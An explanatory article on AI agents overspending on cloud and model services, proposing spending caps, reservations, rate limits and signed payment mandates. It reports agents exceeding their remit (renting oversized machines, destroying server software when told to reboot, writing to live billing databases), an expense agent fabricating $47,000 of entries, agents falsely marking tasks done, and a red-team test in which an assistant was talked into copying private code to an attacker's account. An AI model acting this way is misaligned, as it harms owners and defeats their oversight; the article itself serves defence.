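In May, someone asked an agent to scan DN42, a hobbyists' network, by a deadline, and gave it full access to a cloud account with Amazon Web Services. The agent rented five large machines, although people who knew the network estimated that a $5-a-month server would have been enough. It then ran its setup template repeatedly, which duplicated the machines. The bill was $6,531, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026).

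InfoQ also describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month but was charged $14,000 in a single day after attackers stole its access keys and used them to run Claude. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that Mandiant and Google's threat researchers have seen such fraudulent charges exceed $100,000 in a day. These cases are relevant too, because a spending cap applies whether the agent or a thief is spending the money.

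The largest bill grew slowly, as Amazon used Claude to match author records to the products in its store. The job cost $1.8 million, 860% over budget, and still failed, according to The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed*, which draws on reporting by the Financial Times. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million using Claude for menial coding task* mentions two smaller overruns, $541,000 on a financial auditing tool and $134,000 on a delivery system. Amazon replied that a few isolated examples did not reflect how its teams use AI.

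| Case | Missing limit | Who noticed | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent, $50,000 | Spending or calls per hour | Not reported | Not reported |
| Network scan, $6,531 | Machine size and total spending | The operator, from a card charge | A day later |
| Stolen keys, $14,000 | Which models the keys could use, and total spending | The agency, from the charge | After the money was spent |
| Amazon's author matching, $1.8 million | A stop at the project's budget | Amazon | After about five months |

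Futurism reports a consultant's claim that an unnamed company spent $500 million on Claude in one month because it had set no usage limits for employees. That amount would be far larger than any of these, but the consultant is the only source.

### A hard cap outside the agent

A hard cap would have saved Amazon the most money. If the job cost $1.8 million in total, its budget was about $190,000. At an even pace over five months, it would have spent about $12,000 a day, so a cap set at the budget would have stopped it after 16 days and saved about $1.6 million. Amazon's engineers are now building automatic caps. A cap also has to be close to what the owner means to spend, as Meta's 2023 failure showed.

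The cap has to be enforced by software that the agent can't change, and that software needs an up-to-date count of spending. AWS's budgeting tool uses billing data that can be up to 24 hours late. With such a delay, spending can exceed the cap by as much as the hourly rate times the hours of delay. The network-scanning agent spent an average of $272 an hour, so a $100 cap that relied on this data might not have reduced the $6,531 it spent at all.

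Pinterest's ad system handled late charges by estimating them in advance, and an agent's owner can do something stricter. Before each purchase, the software sets aside the most that the purchase could cost. It allows the purchase only if

$$S + H + c \le L ,$$

where *S* is the spending recorded so far, *H* is the money set aside for purchases whose bills haven't arrived, *c* is the highest possible cost of the new purchase, and *L* is the cap. A late bill then can't push the total over the cap, because the money for it is already in *H*.

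This works only if each purchase has a maximum price. A call to a language model has one if the owner limits the length of the input and the answer. A rented machine has no maximum price, because it keeps costing money until someone turns it off. For the network scan, the software would have had to set aside, say, three hours' rent for each machine and shut the machine down after that time.

A fixed allowance is a simpler version of the same control. According to OpenAI's *Codex Pricing*, customers can use the company's coding agent, Codex, through a plan with usage limits or through an API key that bills them for every token, the unit of text that models process. On 29 July, what looked like a restart loop made 25,000 calls and produced nothing, a Codex user wrote in *GPT-5.6*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. The loop used up the user's entire allowance for that period, but with an API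 key the user would have been billed for the tokens.

Hard caps also interrupt work that the owner wants, and a half-finished job may be worth nothing. Peter Steinberger, who created the agent software OpenClaw, ran up $1.3 million in OpenAI charges in a month with about 100 coding agents. The spending was deliberate, and his employer, OpenAI, is covering it, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. A cap set for an ordinary team would have stopped that work almost at once.

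The seller's meter can also be wrong. In November 2026, OpenAI told Codex users that it had been undercounting the usage from some requests and that they would now reach their limits sooner. *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box* (Gupta, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave no figures. A long job planned around the old count might stop early.

### Limits on speed and on single purchases

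An hourly spending limit would have been the most useful control for the accounting agent. At $830 a minute, the agent would have reached a $1,000 limit in little over a minute. Advertisers needed the same kind of limit when Meta used up their daily budgets within an hour in the 2025 holiday season. However, an hourly limit slows down legitimate bursts of work, such as a month-end reconciliation. It also misses slow waste. Amazon's failed job averaged about $500 an hour, so a $1,000 limit might never have stopped it.

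A price limit per purchase is the equivalent of a bid cap in advertising. A working bid cap could have kept advertisers out of Meta's overpriced auctions in February 2024. Owners of cloud accounts can get a similar effect by blocking rentals of large machines. Tobias Schmidt, the AWS consultant who described the agency's $14,000 charge, recommends this. Such a block would have stopped the network-scanning agent from renting the machines it chose.

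Many small purchases can still get past a price limit, just as many small ad deals can get past an approval threshold. The network-scanning agent might have rented 50 small machines instead of five large ones. A limit of $10 per call would not have stopped the accounting agent, whose calls cost about $3.30. And when an owner wants something that costs more than the limit, a person has to make an exception.

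### Limits for an agent that spends $200 a day

Suppose a small company has an agent that buys data, model calls and cloud time for about $200 a day, mostly over eight working hours. Reports of its spending arrive 20 minutes late. The company might set these limits:

- $25 per purchase
- $40 in any 60 minutes
- $300 a day
- $6,500 a month

Normal work costs about $25 an hour, so the hourly limit leaves room for a busy hour. The company's software enforces this limit by setting money aside before each purchase. The daily cap relies on the late reports, as many billing systems do.

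If a fault makes the agent spend *R* dollars an hour, it can keep going for a third of an hour after it reaches $300. The most it can spend in a day is therefore

$$300 + \tfrac{R}{3} \;\text{ without the hourly limit, and }\; 300 + \min\!\left(\tfrac{R}{3},\, 40\right) \text{ with it.}$$

| Rate of spending during the fault | No caps, for 24 hours | Daily cap only | Daily cap and hourly limit |
|---|---|---|---|
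| $75 an hour, three times normal | $1,800 | $325 | $325 |
| $272 an hour, like the network scan | $6,531 | $391 | $340 |
| $50,000 an hour, like the accounting agent | $1.2 million | about $17,000 | $340 |

The hourly limit matters far more in a fast fault than in a slow one, where it makes little difference. At the accounting agent's rate, spending passes $300 in 22 seconds, and the agent spends another $16,667 before the stop takes effect. The limit also gives people more time to react, since the agent needs about seven hours to reach the daily cap even if the fault starts at midnight.

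If the hourly limit relied on the same late reports as the daily cap, it would prevent almost none of the $17,000 loss. If it reset at the start of each clock hour, the agent could spend $40 at 1:59 and another $40 at 2:00, which would raise the $340 in the table to $380.

If the company can set money aside for the hourly limit, it can do the same for the daily cap, and then the agent can spend at most $300. It should still keep the late reports as a second check, because if its own software failed, the agent could again spend $17,000 in a fast fault. The company could reduce that risk by keeping only $600 of prepaid credit with the seller, provided the seller stops sales when the credit reaches zero.

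The monthly limit is for slow waste. An agent that spent $299 every day would never reach the daily cap, but over 30 days it would spend $8,970 instead of the expected $6,000. The monthly limit keeps the excess to $500.

### Stopping without results and asking for more

An automatic stop when spending rises without results could have caught Meta's failures, the Codex user's loop, and the accounting agent that kept paying for attempts that didn't fix the record. An alarm based only on the number of calls might have stopped the wrong job, because the Codex user had run bigger jobs earlier in July that finished without trouble.

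Suppose the $200-a-day agent usually produces one result, such as a completed report, for every $5, and that results arrive independently. The chance of spending $35 without a result is *e*⁻⁷, or about 0.09%. With 40 results a day, stopping the agent after $35 without a result would interrupt normal work about once every four weeks. Raising the limit to $50 would reduce that to about once every 18 months. A real fault would then cost $15 more. The company could accept a later stop on research jobs, which may produce nothing for hours and then succeed.

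This control fails if the agent can count its own results. Autobidders learned from fake leads, and a general agent may likewise mark a task as finished when it isn't. The company should count something the agent doesn't produce alone, such as a passing test or a delivery that staff confirm.

Waiting can also cost money. *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day*, by the software company Relux Works, examined an archive of 3,808 Codex sessions. Half of all the input tokens went to the 52 sessions in which users had turned on a mode that keeps working towards a goal. The mode restarted the model 0.03 seconds after each turn, and each time the model checked whether a job had finished, it had to reread a long history. Because OpenAI sells the tokens and also writes the software that decides how often to use them, it has a conflict of interest like that of a platform that runs both the auction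 and the bidder. That doesn't mean OpenAI wastes tokens on purpose, and the metering error that Gupta describes favoured customers.

There is less evidence for requiring approval to raise spending limits, although Meta's paused-by-default campaigns show why approval to start isn't enough. None of the four cases includes a report of an agent raising its own limit. The closest is the network scan, whose owner had approved the job but not each new set of machines. Requiring approval for every expansion would have stopped the duplicates. The agent also had full access to the account, so it could presumably have changed any budget its owner had set there.

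Owners will have to revise their limits often. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently been doubling at about that rate. At that pace, the $200-a-day agent would need $300 a day after about 18 days. The company could avoid frequent requests by setting the cap at $3,000, but then it would have the same problem as the advertisers whose caps were many times their normal spending.

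Approvals take staff time, and a person who receives many requests may stop reading them. An approver who relies on the agent's own account of the facts adds little protection. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how Amazon increased human involvement after crashes of its retail website that followed "inaccurate advice" an AI agent had taken from an old wiki. A request for more money should therefore include spending and results taken from records that the agent can't edit.

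### Records, tests and refunds

PwC could find missing advertising money because buyers and sellers kept separate records of the same ad. An accountant caught an expense agent's fabrications in a similar way, according to DZone's *I Watched an AI Agent Fabricate $47,000 in Expenses*, an engineer's account of an unnamed company. When the agent couldn't read a faded or handwritten receipt, it invented a plausible restaurant. Over three weeks it created 340 entries totaling just over $47,000. During a routine reconciliation, the accountant looked up one of the restaurants and found that its address was a parking garage.

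The entries averaged about $138, so a limit on each expense would probably have missed them. Comparing the entries with bank or card records each day might have caught the first ones much sooner. This takes staff time and storage, and it fails if both sets of records come from the same source. Guidehouse's checks on Meta had the same weakness.

Owners should also keep their own logs, because a software update can make an agent's logs less useful. In June 2026, OpenAI began encrypting messages between some Codex agents. A user complained that this removed the readable record of which tasks the agents had given each other (ignatremizov, in *Regression*). An owner who logs each call an agent makes to a paid service would still have a record of what it bought, though not why.

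None of these records shows whether the spending was worthwhile. Amazon had a leaderboard that ranked employees by how much AI they used, and dropped it after some of them inflated their usage. The leaderboard, like a count of credited sales, rewarded activity that may have achieved nothing.

Checking 200 randomly chosen matches from Amazon's author-matching project would have been cheap. If 20% of all matches were wrong, the sample would normally have shown an error rate between about 14% and 26%. The news reports don't explain why the project failed, so wrong matches may not have been the reason. But a small trial would at least have tested the system before Amazon spent $1.8 million on it.

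A check on accuracy doesn't show whether the agent adds anything. eBay measured what its search ads added by switching them off in some regions, and an agent's owner can run a similar test. Suppose a company gives its agent a random 400 of 800 sales prospects, and its staff handle the other 400 as before. The agent's group buys at a rate of 12% and the other at 10%. The agent's group bought a fifth more, but the difference of two percentage points is smaller than its standard error of 2.2 points, so chance could easily explain it. The company would need many more prospects, and during the test it would give up whatever the agent could have added to the second group. It couldn't run this test for a one-off purchase, such as a new warehouse system.

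A refund agreed in advance settles who pays for overspending, though it doesn't prevent it. Google automatically credits advertisers for spending above its limits, whereas Meta made them apply for refunds after the 2023 failure. After negotiation, AWS cut the network-scanning bill from $6,531 to $1,894, but the operator couldn't have counted on that beforehand.

Good records don't guarantee a refund. A Codex customer wrote in *How OpenAI lost a paying customer over $160 it refuses to explain* (2026) that a balance of 491.8 credits fell to zero within one second, though the application's logs showed no usage during that second. The customer also reported buying another 1,000 credits for $48.40 that never appeared. The post gives only one side of the dispute, but it shows why a customer would want a deadline for an answer and a rule about whose records count.

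A seller has little reason to pay for mistakes made by a customer's agent if it provided what the agent ordered, as AWS did with the machines. But a seller can reasonably promise to cover any spending above a cap that it agreed to enforce, which would also give it a reason to report spending faster. It might charge more for this, and customers might become less careful. Such a promise would have helped the network-scanning operator only if AWS had offered an enforced cap and the operator had set one.

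### Signed mandates and card limits

Payment companies are building limits into the payment itself. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy. The owner signs the exact items and price if present, or signs conditions in advance, such as a maximum price, if the agent will shop alone. A seller can check the signature, so the agent can't raise the maximum unnoticed.

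The same month, OpenAI and Stripe, a payments company, announced the Agentic Commerce Protocol. Each of its payment tokens works with only one seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time. Visa and Mastercard also announced card credentials for agents in 2025. The issuer of an ordinary virtual card can already refuse a payment that is too large, takes spending over the limit for a set period or goes to a type of shop that isn't allowed.

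| Payment control | What it can limit | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Signed mandate | Items, price and other conditions | A bad purchase that meets the conditions |
| Token for one seller | Amount and time with that seller | Spending through other tokens |
| Card with limits | Size of a charge, total for a period, kind of shop | Debts for services that bill later |

A mandate alone doesn't limit total spending either. If an owner signs a mandate that allows up to $50 per purchase and the agent may use it repeatedly, someone has to keep a running total. The card issuer can do this well because it approves each payment before the money moves, but it can't count purchases the agent makes through another card or account.

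These controls work best when the buyer pays at the time of the order. Cloud and model companies often bill after the customer has used the service. With a $500 limit on the network-scanning operator's card, the issuer could have refused the $6,531 charge, but the operator would still have owed AWS the money. The accounting agent's cloud charges posed the same problem. For services like these, the limit has to apply to usage, before the customer owes the money.

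### Where the comparison fails

An autobidder chooses bids in auctions that a platform runs. It may buy useless ads, but it can't hire a lawyer or sign a lease. A general agent may be able to choose new suppliers, accept contracts and change its own settings, so its owner has to limit these actions as well as its spending.

A small first payment can commit a company to a much larger total. If the $200-a-day agent signs up for a $20-a-month service with a two-year minimum, the first payment is within its $25 limit, but the company owes $480 over the two years. The limit should therefore apply to the full commitment, which requires a person or some other software to read the terms, including the rules on renewal and cancellation.

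A list of approved suppliers helps, but an agent can still misuse a supplier on the list. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a security test in which Mandiant persuaded a company's AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorised exercise, and gave it access to an account Mandiant controlled on GitHub, a site for storing code. GitHub was an approved site, so the assistant was able to copy the company's private code to that account. A spending cap would not have prevented this, because the assistant didn't need to buy anything.

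A budget also doesn't limit damage to the owner's own systems. A Codex user wrote that an agent told to reboot a server ran other scripts and destroyed software on it, which cost more than $10,000 (lasertiger, in *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*). The accounting agent disrupted live business transactions because it could write directly to the company's billing databases. Churchill suggests letting such an agent propose corrections while a person or a second check applies them. Tom's Hardware reports that AWS reduced its agents' permissions after outages earlier in the year. Before that, an agent had the same permissions as the senior engineer it worked for.

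Statistical checks also work better for ads than for most other spending. An autobidder makes thousands of similar purchases, so an unusual price or a run without sales soon stands out. An agent that buys a laptop, legal advice and a flight gives its owner little basis for comparison. The owner would have to get other quotes or have someone review the larger purchases one by one.

Advertisers could ask one seller for a refund, and the platform could credit the same account. A general agent may split its spending among ten sellers with different refund policies, or pay someone who can't be found. AgentRisk (2026), a public list of agent failures, includes a February 2026 case in which an agent with a cryptocurrency wallet sent $250,000 instead of $4. The entry is weak evidence of what happened, but cryptocurrency transfers generally can't be reversed unless the recipient agrees. An owner could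 keep only $100 in the agent's wallet and hold any payment to a new recipient for 24 hours. The delay would rule out some urgent purchases, but it would give a person time to cancel a mistaken transfer.
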